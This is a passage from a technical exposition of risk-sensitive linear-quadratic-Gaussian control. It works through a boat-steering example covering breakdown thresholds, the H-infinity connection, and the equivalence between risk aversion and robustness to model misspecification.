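At θW = −1 the designer cancels only 37%, saving fuel and counting on the water to bring the boat back some of the time. The boat wanders further than the LQG boat but uses half as much squared thrust. Its average cost is 17% higher than with the LQG gain.

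The mildly risk-averse designer, at θW = 0.2, cancels 72%. The average cost is only 2% higher, and each extra step adds about 10% less variance to the total cost. At θW = 0.4 the designer cancels 88%, so the boat starts each second almost on the line, and the only large error left comes from the latest push. The average cost is then 12% higher than with the LQG gain, mostly because of the extra thrust.

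The variance of the total cost is slightly higher at θW = 0.4 than at 0.2, but still below the LQG figure. A more risk-averse designer accepts this because the exponential criterion penalises the whole upper tail of the cost, not just its variance. Cui and colleagues give an equation for the certain equivalent of any fixed linear feedback rule, so each gain can be evaluated under another designer's θ. With W = 1 and θ = 0.2, the certain equivalent per step is 1.106 for the LQG gain of 0.618 and 1.058 for the optimal gain of 0.725. At θ = 0.4, it is infinite in a long run for both of those gains and 1.752 for the new optimal gain of 0.884.

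These gains depend on θ and W only through their product. With θ = 0.2 and W = 1, the gain is 0.725, and doubling W changes it as much as doubling θ would. In still water, where W = 0, the gain equals the LQG gain whatever the designer's θ.

Risk aversion also doesn't necessarily worsen average performance much in larger systems. An example from Stanford University has a chain of linked state variables, of which only the last is penalized, and only at the end of the run. Control penalties increase along the chain, and the noise weakens. The table gives the results for three controllers, each optimal for a different θ.

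| Controller designed for | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Certain equivalent at θ = 1.25 | Certain equivalent at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 | 0.511 | 1.062 |
| θ = 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.474 | 0.792 |
| θ = 2 | 0.386 | 0.348 | 0.510 | 0.735 |

Increasing θ from 0 to 1.25 raises the mean cost by 5% and lowers the standard deviation by 8%. Increasing it further to 2 raises the mean by another 15% and hardly reduces the standard deviation, but the certain equivalent at θ = 2 still falls by 7%. As with the boat, most of the benefit of a large θ is in the tail.

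### Continuous time and Jacobson's solution

When the controller acts continuously, the system equation is dx = (Ax + Bu)dt plus noise, with covariance W per unit of time. The sum in the cost becomes an integral, and the backward recursion becomes a differential equation:

−dΠ/dt = AᵀΠ + ΠA + Q − Π(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − θW)Π

with the thrust u = −R⁻¹BᵀΠx. The designer solves it backwards from the price of the final state. At θ = 0 it is the ordinary LQG Riccati equation, and the only new term is θΠWΠ.

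Jacobson solved the discrete-time and continuous-time problems in 1973 for a controller that observes the whole state. He concluded that the certainty-equivalence principle does not hold, because the noise covariance affects the optimal controller. He also showed that the same controllers solve certain games without noise. The discrete-time derivation above is a version of his result in later notation.

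*Generalised risk-sensitive control with full and partial state observation* includes a short proof that also covers the classical continuous-time problem. Add together the cost so far, ½xᵀΠx, and a constant term that changes with time, then multiply by θ and take the exponential. Call the result G. If Π satisfies the Riccati equation, G has an expected rate of change of

½θG(u + R⁻¹BᵀΠx)ᵀR(u + R⁻¹BᵀΠx)

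At the end of the run, G equals exp(θC), and its starting value does not depend on the controls. For positive θ, the rate is zero if u = −R⁻¹BᵀΠx and positive otherwise, so any other thrust raises E[exp(θC)]. For negative θ, the designer wants to maximize E[exp(θC)], and any other thrust lowers it.

### A mistake in the gain

The continuous-time thrust formula contains Π, not Π̃, and is the same as in LQG control. Noise affects it only by changing Π. Over a short step of length h, the noise covariance is hW, and Π̃ is approximately Π + hθΠWΠ. As h shrinks, the difference between Π̃ and Π vanishes from the gain but still affects the Riccati equation, because the change in Π over the step is also proportional to h.

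The difference matters in discrete time, where the web notes *Risk-Sensitive Control* wrongly put Π in the gain and call the control formula identical to the LQG one. In the example of the boat that never stops, with θW = 0.4, this mistake would give a gain of 1.884/2.884, or 0.653, even with the correct Π. The right gain is 0.884 and the LQG gain is 0.618, so the mistake would remove most of the effect of risk aversion. In the one-step problem it would remove all of the effect, because Π there is the terminal cost weight, which does not depend on noise.

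An exercise in the same notes uses Π̃, and its answer is correct. With A = 0.9, B = 1, Q = 1, R = 0.1, W = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, the gain rises from 0.823 to 0.833. Π only rises from 1.074 to 1.075, so using Π instead of Π̃ in the gain formula would give 0.823 again.

### Nonlinear systems

Most real systems are not linear, but designers can improve a plan for them by solving a series of LEQG problems. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (Roulet, Fazel and colleagues, 2019) analyses the usual method. The designer starts with a sequence of commands and the path the system would follow under them without noise. Near that path, the designer approximates the system as linear and the cost as quadratic. Solving the resulting LEQG problem gives a direction in which to change the commands. The designer takes a step in that direction and repeats the process.

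Here the designer chooses the commands in advance, which changes the condition for a finite score. In the linear case, these commands cannot alter how far the noise carries the system from its planned path, so whether the score is finite depends on θ, the noise, the system and the cost weights, but not on the commands. Roulet and colleagues note that dynamic programming checks this condition during the backward pass.

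Farshidian and Buchli developed an algorithm of this kind without a guarantee of convergence. Roulet and colleagues show that the usual method minimises an approximate criterion, in which the noise causes Gaussian deviations from the planned path. They prove that adding a penalty on large changes to the commands makes the method converge to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement in the approximate criterion.

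### Prescribing the final spread

Sometimes the designer wants to specify the spread of the final state rather than only penalize that state, for example so that the boat arrives at a dock with a given accuracy. Cherian and colleagues study this problem, called covariance steering, in continuous time. The state starts with a given Gaussian distribution and must end with another given one, and the designer looks for the feedback rule that does this with the lowest certain equivalent.

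The optimal feedback rule is still u = −R⁻¹BᵀΠx, and Π satisfies the same Riccati equation. But there is no terminal cost to give Π a final value, so the equation can't be solved backward from the end. The designer has to find an initial value of Π that brings the state covariance to its target at the final time, and each trial value changes the feedback throughout.

For θ = 0, this problem has an explicit solution when the noise enters through the same channels as the controls, with W = BR⁻¹Bᵀ. The unknown starting value then satisfies a quadratic matrix equation with two explicit candidate solutions, only one of which keeps Π finite throughout the run. When θ is not zero, the identities that lead to the quadratic equation fail, and Cherian and colleagues obtain an equation that has no closed-form solution in general.

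They prove that there is exactly one solution near the LQG solution when θ is close enough to zero, again assuming that W = BR⁻¹Bᵀ. The proof uses the implicit function theorem to show that the known solution at θ = 0 continues smoothly to nearby values of θ, but it doesn't establish how far from zero θ can be. They suspect that the result holds more widely, but have not proved it.

Their numerical example is a continuous-time system similar to the survey boat, with thrust and noise both acting on speed. They solve the equation by Newton's method, starting from the LQG solution, for values of θ from −1 to 1. At the three intermediate times they plot, the spread of the state shrinks steadily as θ rises, even though the state's starting and final distributions stay the same. At θ = 1 the noise term in the Riccati equation cancels the control term, which leaves a linear equation for Π.

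## What happens as risk sensitivity is pushed to its limits?

The boat that never stops has an optimal gain only while θW is below 0.5. At 0.5 and above, every feedback rule has an infinite expected exponential cost, so the criterion can't be used to rank them. This is called breakdown, and the value of θ at which it starts is called the critical θ.

Suppose a boat receives one last random push, with variance W, after its final thrust. The thrust can set the mean of the boat's final position but not its variance, which is W. The final cost is half the square of this Gaussian position, so the expected exponential of θ times the cost is infinite once θW reaches 1, whatever the controller does.

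When two pushes remain, the designer can respond to the first, but doing so uses thrust and leaves some offset. Just after the first push, an offset of x has a cost-to-go of ½Πx² plus a constant, where Π = 1 + 1/(2 − θW). The score is finite only if θWΠ is below 1, so the critical θW is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Π is larger when more of the run remains, so longer runs have a lower critical θW. In an endless run, Π reaches 2 at breakdown, and the critical θW is 0.5.

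The last column of the table applies when the designer fixes every thrust in advance. Roulet and colleagues show that in that case the critical θW is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix describing how the pushes accumulate in the cost.

| Pushes to come | Critical θW with feedback | Critical θW with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.198 |
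| 4 | 0.504 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.022 |
| endless | 0.5 | 0 |

Without feedback the pushes add up, and in a long enough run any positive θ causes breakdown. Feedback stops the fall at 0.5.

Because the critical value depends on the horizon, a designer's preferences can change during a run. A designer with θW = 0.55 is above the critical value with three pushes to come and below it with two. At the start of a three-push run, this designer is indifferent between careful steering and not steering at all. One second later, with two pushes left, the same designer prefers to cancel 96% of the offset.

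### Close to the limit

As θ approaches the critical value, the matrix Π̃ that weights the expected offset goes to infinity. The optimal thrust therefore approaches the one that makes the expected offset zero, and the gain of the one-dimensional boat tends to 1 for any horizon. With W = 1 and an infinite horizon, the gain is 0.884 at θ = 0.4 and 0.987 at θ = 0.49. The certain equivalent per step roughly doubles over the same range, from 1.75 to 3.71, and grows without limit as θ approaches the critical value.

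Although the score is infinite, the controller remains ordinary. A boat with a gain of 1 has an average cost of 1 per step, 24% above the LQG minimum of 0.809.

van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, work through a continuous-time example in which the thrust itself has no limit. Only the final distance and the thrust carry a price. With all weights and W equal to 1, and τ seconds left, the critical θ is 1 + 1/τ and the gain is

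1/(1 + τ(1 − θ))

For θ below 1, the gain starts small and grows as the deadline approaches. At θ = 1 it is constant. At θ = 1.5 it is 2 with one second left, 4 with 1.5 seconds left, and infinite with two seconds left, where breakdown begins. Cancelling the boat's whole expected offset instantly takes infinite thrust, though a boat that moves in one-second steps can do it with finite thrust.

Working close to the limit is also risky because the designer has to know where the limit is. If a designer sets θ = 0.49 for an endless run in the belief that W is 1, and W is really 1.03, the controller is past breakdown. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Xu, Gao and He, 2025) studies a controller that has to learn A and B from repeated runs. It proves that, under a condition that guarantees informative data, the controller's accumulated loss grows only slightly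 faster than the logarithm of the number of runs. But the bound on this loss contains a factor that goes to infinity as θ rises towards a threshold.

Rescaling the cost can also cause breakdown. With θW held at 0.3, doubling Q, Qₙ and R has the same effect as raising θW to 0.6, which is past the limit for an infinite horizon. For a fixed θ, such scaling changes the optimal controller, although Xu and colleagues remark that it does not.

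### The worst disturbance

H-infinity control reaches the same limit without using probability. The designer treats the disturbance as an unknown signal and works out how much damage a signal of a given energy could do, where energy is the sum of the signal's squared values over time. For the boat, the disturbance energy is the sum of w², and the output energy is the sum of x² + u², which is twice the quadratic cost.

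Cui and colleagues define the H-infinity norm as the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size, where size is the square root of energy. The squared norm is therefore the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy.

Suppose the boat has a gain K of at most 1 and the water pushes it steadily by 1 metre a second. The boat settles at a distance of 1/K, where the thrust balances the push. Each second then adds 1/K² + 1 to the output energy and 1 to the disturbance energy, so the ratio is 1 + 1/K². No other pattern of pushes gives a higher ratio at these gains. When K is above 1, the worst pattern is a push that reverses every second, and the ratio is (1 + K²)/(2 − K)².

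Both formulas give 2 when K = 1 and more for every other gain. With K = 1, the boat's position always equals the last push and its thrust is equal and opposite, so the ratio is 2 for every pattern.

The smallest achievable norm γ is therefore √2, so 1/γ² is 0.5, which is also the critical θ when W = 1. The two values are connected because a linear controller with a worst energy ratio of g has a finite score in a long run whenever θ is below 1/g. If some linear controller had a ratio below 2, its score would be finite for some θ above 0.5, but no controller has a finite score there. The endless-run criterion that Cui and colleagues use has 1/γ² in place of the θ used here, and they also require γ to exceed the smallest value for which any controller has a finite score.

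The table compares the earlier gains with the gain of 1, all with W = 1.

| Gain K | Average cost per step | Worst energy ratio | Limit on θ for this gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.366 | 0.948 | 8.46 | 0.118 |
| 0.618 (LQG) | 0.809 | 3.62 | 0.276 |
| 0.725 | 0.825 | 2.90 | 0.344 |
| 0.884 | 0.903 | 2.28 | 0.439 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

The last column shows why the LQG gain had an infinite score at θ = 0.4. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) points out that minimising the stationary LEQG criterion implicitly constrains the H-infinity norm, even though it looks like an unconstrained search over gains. Any gain that violates the constraint has an infinite score.

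### Glover and Doyle's result

Many controllers can meet the same H-infinity bound. For the endless boat, every gain from about 0.82 to 1.07 keeps the worst energy ratio below 2.5. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that the stationary risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximises an entropy integral among all controllers meeting the bound.

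The integral comes from looking at the disturbance one frequency at a time. A sum of oscillations can represent any disturbance, from a steady push to one that reverses every second. Let g be the factor by which the controlled boat multiplies the energy of an oscillation at a given frequency. When the disturbance is Gaussian noise with W = 1, each frequency contributes the square of a Gaussian variable to the cost, with a scale set by g. The certain equivalent of ½x² for a standard Gaussian x was −(1/2θ) ln(1 − θ). Scaling by g and averaging gives the long-run score per step:

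−(1/2θ) × average over frequencies of ln(1 − θg)

For K = 0.884 and θ = 0.4, this gives 1.752, the same as the Riccati recursion. If θ = 1/γ², where γ is now the bound the designer has chosen, the average of ln(1 − θg) is the entropy integral up to a positive factor. For positive θ, maximising this integral is the same as minimising the score. If the worst energy ratio must stay below 2.5, θ is 0.4 and the chosen gain is 0.884.

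Near θ = 0, the score is half the average of g, which is the LQG criterion. As θ grows, the logarithm gives more weight to frequencies where g is large. The LQG boat multiplies the energy of a steady push by 3.62 and the energy of a push that reverses every second by 0.72, with an average of 1.62 over all frequencies. The boat with a gain of 1 has g = 2 at every frequency. Risk aversion flattens the response, which lowers the peak but raises the average.

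A companion journal paper, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), describes all such controllers using two Riccati equations, even when the controller can't observe the system's state directly. It uses Whittle's sign convention for the risk-sensitive criterion. Later authors also reversed the sign of the entropy, so *Solutions to the H-Infinity General Distance Problem Which Minimize an Entropy Integral* (1990) minimises a quantity of the kind that Glover and Doyle maximise. This entropy is a property of the controlled system's frequency response, not the relative entropy between two probability distributions.

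### Extreme risk seeking

For negative θ, the gain falls towards zero as θ goes to minus infinity. The table continues the endless boat with W = 1.

| θ | Gain | Average cost per step | Certain equivalent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| −1 | 0.366 | 0.948 | 0.431 |
| −10 | 0.084 | 3.13 | 0.124 |
| −100 | 0.0098 | 25.6 | 0.023 |

These designers do better and better by their own scoring, while their average cost rises without limit. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) describes the plan behind this behaviour. The risk-seeking planner chooses the noise as well as the thrust, as though it controlled both, with a penalty for implausible noise. In the one-step problem with a starting offset of 2 metres, W = 1 and θ = −8, the planner uses a thrust of only 0.2 metres towards the line and assumes the water will push it another 1.6 metres. A push at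 least that helpful happens about 5% of the time.

If a system is unstable without control, the optimal controller can even fail to stabilise it. Suppose the boat's offset grows by 20% a second when nobody steers, and the other numbers are unchanged. The optimal controller then fails to stabilise the boat once θW is below about −4.2. At θW = −10, the expected offset still grows by about 10% a second. The average cost per step then grows without limit as the run gets longer, yet the certain equivalent per step stays finite.

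van den Broek and colleagues explain the limit as extreme optimism. The score tends to the lowest cost that luck could produce, and thrust would only add to it. They find that an extreme pessimist may do nothing either. If the worst possible cost is finite and the noise is able to bring it about whatever the controller does, control is pointless. The boat never reaches this kind of despair, because its cost has no maximum and breakdown comes first.

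Moehle calls the infinite score on the risk-averse side "neurotic breakdown", a name Stanford University also uses. "Euphoric breakdown" is the opposite case, in which the best score is minus infinity. It can happen only if the designer can also collect unlimited rewards. It can't happen to the boat, because a cost that is never negative can't have a negative certain equivalent.

### What breakdown means for a decision maker

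Past the critical θ, the designer's preferences are hard to defend. A feedback rule that does everything another does but also wastes fuel on every run ranks equal to it, because both scores are infinite. The exponential criterion rules out dominated choices only while the scores are finite.

The same designer would accept a sure cost of a million to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of making the run, since a billionth of an infinite expected disutility is still infinite. This violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, which requires that a gamble between the best and worst options be preferable to a certain intermediate one when the chance of the worst is small enough. The exponential disutility therefore can't represent preferences that meet their conditions over all the gambles in such a problem.

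One defence is that the infinity is an artefact of the model, which combines a disutility with no upper limit and a Gaussian distribution that gives some probability to a push of any size. Real water can push a boat only a limited distance, and a lost boat costs a finite amount. Roulet and colleagues note that if the dynamics are bounded, the risk-sensitive objective is well defined for every θ.

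Capping the cost keeps the certain equivalent finite, but when θ is large the answer depends heavily on the cap. Suppose a boat centred on the line has one push to come, with W = 1 and θ = 1.2, and the designer caps the cost at 50, the cost of being 10 metres off. The certain equivalent is then 7.8. It rises to 32 if the cap is 200, the cost of being 20 metres off. Pushes of more than 10 metres have a probability of about 10⁻²³, yet the designer's guess about their cost determines the answer. At θ = 0.5 the certain equivalent is 0.693 with either cap. Breakdown in the idealised problem therefore corresponds to a real threshold, beyond which the decision depends on outcomes that nobody will ever see.

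Gaussian tails may not exaggerate the chance of large pushes. If the distribution of pushes has heavier tails, falling off like exp(−|w|) for example, the expected exponential of a squared position is infinite for every positive θ. Tsiamis objects that the exponential criterion therefore excludes the noise that carries the most risk. Tsiamis's alternative, which limits how unpredictable the state penalty is, requires only that the noise have a finite fourth moment.

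In one of Tsiamis's examples, an aerial robot moves along a line with no penalty on thrust. At each step, a gust pushes it by β with probability 1/β. For β = 10, the LQG controller steers for −1, so the robot ends each step at −1 or, after a gust, at 9. Under the tightest risk limit, the controller steers for −5 and the robot ends at −5 or 5. An exponential criterion would also stay finite here because the noise is bounded, and its target approaches −5 as θ grows.

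The critical θ also measures how well a controller can limit the worst energy ratio, regardless of anyone's preferences. For the endless boat it is 0.5 because no linear controller can keep that ratio below 2. This bound depends on the boat, its thruster and the cost weights, not on Gaussian tails. The fixed plan's critical θ is zero in a long run, so its energy ratio has no bound.

The energy ratio also determines how much modelling error the controller is guaranteed to tolerate. Cui and colleagues use the small-gain theorem, under which a controlled system with an H-infinity norm below γ stays stable under any stable modelling error with an H-infinity norm of at most 1/γ. Suppose the boat's offset actually grows by 45% a second without steering and the thruster is 30% weaker than the designer believed. The LQG gain of 0.618 multiplies the expected offset by 1.45 − 0.7 × 0.618, or about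 1.02, each second, so the boat slowly drifts away from the line. A gain of 1 multiplies it by 0.75, so the boat stays near the line.

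## Is a risk-averse controller afraid of chance or of a wrong model?

A gain chosen out of risk aversion also kept the boat near its line when the thruster was weaker than the designer believed. Protection against chance and protection against a wrong model both come from one identity. For positive θ, a designer who minimises the certain equivalent makes exactly the same choices as one who cares only about average cost but suspects that the noise model is wrong.

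### Reweighting the outcomes

Let P be the distribution of outcomes in the designer's model and Q any alternative. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)]

where E_Q is the average under Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, describe it as the expected difference between the log-likelihoods of the two models, so it measures how strongly data from Q would tend to count against P.

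The identity, for positive θ, is

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] = maximum over Q of { E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ }

A hypothetical opponent chooses Q to maximize the average cost minus a penalty of 1/θ per unit of relative entropy of Q relative to P. When θ is small, the large penalty keeps Q close to P, and the result is close to the ordinary expected cost.

The proof takes three lines. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θC) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Its definition gives log(Q*/P) = θC − log E[exp(θC)]. Averaging log(Q/P) = log(Q/Q*) + log(Q*/P) under Q and rearranging gives

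E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] − D(Q‖Q*)/θ

The last term is zero if Q = Q* and lowers the total otherwise, so Q* is the opponent's best choice. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) credits the identity to Dai Pra and colleagues and calls it the duality between free energy and entropy.

The even gamble between costs of 0 and 10 illustrates the trade-off at θ = 0.1, where the opponent incurs a penalty of 10 per unit of relative entropy.

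| Probability the opponent gives to the cost of 10 | Average cost | Price of the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.20 | 5.80 |
| 0.731 | 7.31 | 1.11 | 6.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.68 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.93 | 3.07 |

The best choice is e/(e + 1), or 0.731, because exp(θC) is e for the high cost and 1 for the low one. With this choice, the difference equals the certain equivalent of the gamble, 6.20.

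For negative θ, the maximum becomes a minimum and the opponent becomes a helper, who lowers the average cost but incurs a penalty for each departure from P. At θ = −0.1, the helper gives the high cost a probability of 0.269. The average cost is then 2.69, and adding the penalty of 1.11 gives the certain equivalent of 3.80.

Breakdown occurs when the opponent's net gain has no upper limit. Suppose C = ½x² and x is Gaussian with variance 1. The opponent does best by raising the variance to some value s, which adds ½(s − 1) to the average cost and ½(s − 1 − ln s) to the relative entropy. At θ = 0.5 the best choice is s = 2, which gives the certain equivalent of 0.693. At θ = 1 the linear terms cancel, leaving a net gain of ½ ln s, which grows without limit as s increases.

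### An opponent who pushes the boat

In a control problem with Gaussian noise, the opponent chooses a distribution for each push. Suppose the boat's expected offset after thrust is m, the push is w with variance W, and the cost is ½(m + w)². Multiplying the density of w by exp(θ(m + w)²/2) gives another Gaussian, with mean θWm/(1 − θW) and variance W/(1 − θW). The opponent therefore pushes the boat, on average, further in the direction of its existing offset and makes the push more variable.

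Only the change of mean affects the steering. The extra variance adds the same amount to the score whatever the thrust, so the designer can assume a simpler opponent who may shift the mean by v but can't change the variance. The relative entropy of such a shift is v²/(2W), and the penalty for it is v²/(2θW). With W = 1 and θ = 0.25, the simpler opponent adds a constant of 0.5 to the score instead of 0.575, and the best thrust is the same. In continuous time this difference disappears, because any change in the variance of continuous noise has infinite relative entropy, so the opponent can only shift the mean.

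For a run of many steps, this leads to the game that Jacobson found in 1973. The noise drops out and the opponent pushes the boat directly:

x' = Ax + Bu + v

The designer chooses u to minimise, and the opponent chooses v to maximise,

C − (1/2θ) Σ vₜᵀW⁻¹vₜ

The noise covariance now appears only in the penalty on pushes. The penalty is small in directions where the noise is strong, and pushes are impossible in directions where there is no noise. Apart from how it penalizes pushes, this game is the same as the one between a controller and the worst disturbance in H-infinity control. Jacobson paired this noncooperative game with a cooperative one for risk-seeking designers, in which the second player chooses v to help the controller.

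The opponent's best push is a linear function of the state. If the cost-to-go from the next state z is ½zᵀΠz, pushing a little harder raises it at a rate of Π(m + v), where m = Ax + Bu. The price rises at a rate of W⁻¹v/θ. Both rates are linear, because both quantities are quadratic, and setting them equal gives

v = θWΠ̃(Ax + Bu)

with the same Π̃ = (Π⁻¹ − θW)⁻¹ as in the Riccati recursion. Since the optimal thrust is −Kx, the push is θWΠ̃(A − BK)x. Substituting v back gives the opponent's best result, ½mᵀΠ̃m. This is the part of the certain equivalent that determines the thrust, so the designer's gain K is the same in the game as in the noisy problem. If W⁻¹ − θΠ is not positive definite, the opponent gains from ever larger pushes, and the game breaks down at the same θ as the risk-sensitive criterion.

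In the infinite-horizon, one-dimensional boat problem, this formula reduces to v = −θWu, so the opponent undoes a fixed fraction θW of every thrust. With θ = 0.4 and W = 1, the designer's thrust cancels 88% of the offset, and the opponent undoes 40% of that thrust, which restores 35% of the original offset.

Financial researchers use the same game. In *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026), an investor plays against an opponent who changes the probability model, and each player's best strategy is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

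### The designer who doubts the model

Jacobson's game is a convenient way for a risk-averse designer to calculate a control rule, but Hansen and Sargent treat it as a description of the decision maker's motives. Their decision maker is neutral to risk and has a model of the noise, but regards it as an approximation and wants decisions that work tolerably under similar models. The decision maker imagines an opponent to find where a decision is fragile. If relative entropy is penalized with weight 1/θ, this decision maker uses the same feedback rule as one who trusts the model completely and has risk-sensitivity θ.

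The identity gives the doubter a guarantee. If the true distribution is Q, whatever it may be, then for any controller

average cost ≤ certain equivalent + D(Q‖P)/θ

At θ = 0.4, the endless boat with W = 1 and a gain of 0.884 has a certain equivalent of 1.752 per step. Suppose a steady current that the designer doesn't know about adds 1 metre a second to every push. The relative entropy is 0.5 per step, so the average cost per step can't exceed 1.752 + 0.5/0.4, or about 3.00, and is actually 2.04. The LQG gain of 0.618 gives an average cost of 2.62 in the same current, though it does better than 0.884 when there is no current.

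Backus and colleagues show the same caution in a person who saves. The saver has quadratic preferences over spending and an income that averages 1, with high or low income tending to persist. A saver who trusts this model and has only this period's income of 1 spends all of it. With the degree of doubt in their example, the same saver spends 0.969 and forecasts an income of 0.968 for the next period, where the model predicts 1. Bad times also last longer in the model this saver fears, so the saver responds more strongly to changes in income and wealth.

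Backus and colleagues prove that the equivalence requires only the exponential on one side and relative entropy on the other, so it does not depend on linear dynamics, quadratic costs or Gaussian noise.

### Forecasting with the distorted model

LQG designers can optimise as if they knew the future and then substitute their best forecasts. Although a risk-averse designer's best gain depends on the noise, Hansen and Sargent show that a modified version of this method still works. The optimisation step is unchanged, but the designer forecasts with the opponent's distorted model instead of the trusted one.

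In the one-step boat problem, a designer who knew the push in advance would cancel half of the resulting offset with a thrust of −(2 + push)/2. The trusted model predicts a push of zero, which gives the LQG correction of 1 metre. With θ = 0.25 and W = 1, the distorted model predicts a push of 0.286 metres away from the line, so the risk-averse correction is half of 2.286, or 1.143 metres.

For the endless boat, the thrust under perfect foresight is

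u = −0.618 × (offset + next push + 0.382 × the push after that + 0.382² × the one after that + …)

With θ = 0.4, the distorted model predicts pushes of 0.354, 0.166 and 0.078 times the current offset over the next three seconds, and ever smaller ones later. Their weighted sum is 0.431 times the offset. The gain changes only because of these forecasts, so the thrust is 0.618 × 1.431, or 0.884, times the offset.

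The designer has to treat these pushes as unaffected by steering. Hansen and Sargent arrange this by having the opponent commit at the start to a complete plan that may depend on later random shocks but not on later thrusts. They report that this game has the same outcome as one where both players choose again each period. A designer who instead believed that every push would be 0.354 times the boat's actual offset would have an extra reason to stay near the line, and would use a gain of 0.940.

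This result adds a third controller who acts the same way, one who is risk-neutral and believes the distorted model without doubt. Hansen and Sargent point out that their controller who doubts the model can look like an ordinary Bayesian with these beliefs.

### What could tell the readings apart

An observer who watches someone steer a boat in constant conditions can't tell whether that person is averse to risk or doubts their model. Strzalecki (2011) points out in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that someone who doubts their model in the way Hansen and Sargent describe ranks gambles like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, as long as every gamble rests on that person's own probabilities. Steering through noise is such a gamble when the person steering has estimated the noise themselves.

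Changing the noise helps against only some kinds of doubt. The table gives the best correction, in metres, for the one-step problem. All the designers choose the same correction when W = 1, and each designer who doubts the model imagines an opponent who shifts only the mean.

| Designer | Still water | W = 1 | W = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, θ = 0.25 | 1 | 1.143 | 1.333 |
| Doubter who charges a fixed price for relative entropy | 1 | 1.143 | 1.333 |
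| Doubter who sets a fixed limit on relative entropy | 1 | 1.143 | 1.202 |
| Doubter who fears a shift of up to 0.286 metres, however rough the water | 1.143 | 1.143 | 1.143 |

Hansen and Sargent's doubter, in the second row, behaves like the risk-averse designer in every case. In still water, even a small push would immediately prove the trusted model false, so the push has infinite relative entropy and the doubter ignores it. Backus and colleagues describe a version with a fixed limit on relative entropy, in which the penalty on relative entropy adjusts to the problem. That doubter reacts less to rougher water than Hansen and Sargent's does.

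A more informative experiment changes what the designer knows. Backus and colleagues expect the two readings to diverge when a policy changes the amount of model uncertainty. A survey of the currents, for example, should reassure a designer who doubts the model, but the theory doesn't specify by how much. Hansen and Miao's *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (2018) makes the question more precise by separating three attitudes: aversion to risk when the probabilities are known, doubt about the weights given to different values of an unknown parameter, and doubt about the distribution of outcomes once the parameter is known.

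Suppose each push on the boat is the sum of an unknown current and a random gust, each with mean zero and variance 0.5. Three designers each hold one of these three attitudes, with θ set so that they all start with a correction of 1.143 metres. Measurements then show that there is no current.

| What the designer dislikes | θ | Correction before | Correction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable cost, whatever its source | 0.25 | 1.143 | 1.067 |
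| Possible errors in the odds of each current | 0.5 | 1.143 | 1 |
| Possible errors in the distribution of gusts | 0.5 | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The same pattern appears in Hansen and Miao's own example, where an investor with logarithmic utility learns an unknown growth rate. The penalty for doubting the probabilities is proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the growth rate, so it shrinks as data accumulate, while the penalty for risk is proportional to the variance of the shocks and does not shrink.

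In the same setting, over a short period, the investor's total deduction for the shocks is their variance multiplied by ½ + 1/(2κ), where κ is the weight on the relative-entropy penalty. The ½ comes from the curvature of the logarithm and the 1/(2κ) from doubt about the model, but a single observation of the investor's caution reveals only their sum.

Hansen and Miao also warn against moving these numbers from one setting to another. A coefficient of risk aversion keeps its meaning as the time step shrinks, but the effect of doubts about the growth rate vanishes unless the penalty on those doubts falls in proportion to the step.

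The designer in the last row might also learn about the gusts by watching them. With θ = 0.25 and W = 1, the feared model of the one-step problem shifts the mean push by 0.286 standard deviations. A statistician trying to tell the feared model from the trusted one would be wrong 44% of the time after a single push, and about 8% of the time after 100 independent pushes. Hansen and Sargent use error rates of this kind to judge how much doubt is reasonable, because it is not sensible to fear a model that the data have already ruled out. Risk aversion has no such limit, since a person may dislike variable cost however much data there is. Backus and colleagues suggest that economists may therefore find substantial doubt more plausible than enormous risk aversion, for instance if an estimate from Argentina looks far more cautious than one from the United States.

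*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) builds this kind of learning into the agent's preferences. The agent has a set of simple models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, while θ changes in proportion to how much worse the best simple model fits the data, per observation, than the best model in a much wider class. If one of the simple models is right, the agent behaves in the long run like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If none is right and behaviour settles down, θ converges to a positive value that reflects how badly the best one fits. The agent ends up planning for the worst case if it reacts too strongly to poor fit, or ignoring the poor fit if it reacts too weakly.

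Lanzani gives an example in which ignoring the problem loses money. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a gambler considers only two possibilities, 90% and 40%. Of these, 40% fits the data better, so the gambler ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average, while not betting would lose nothing.

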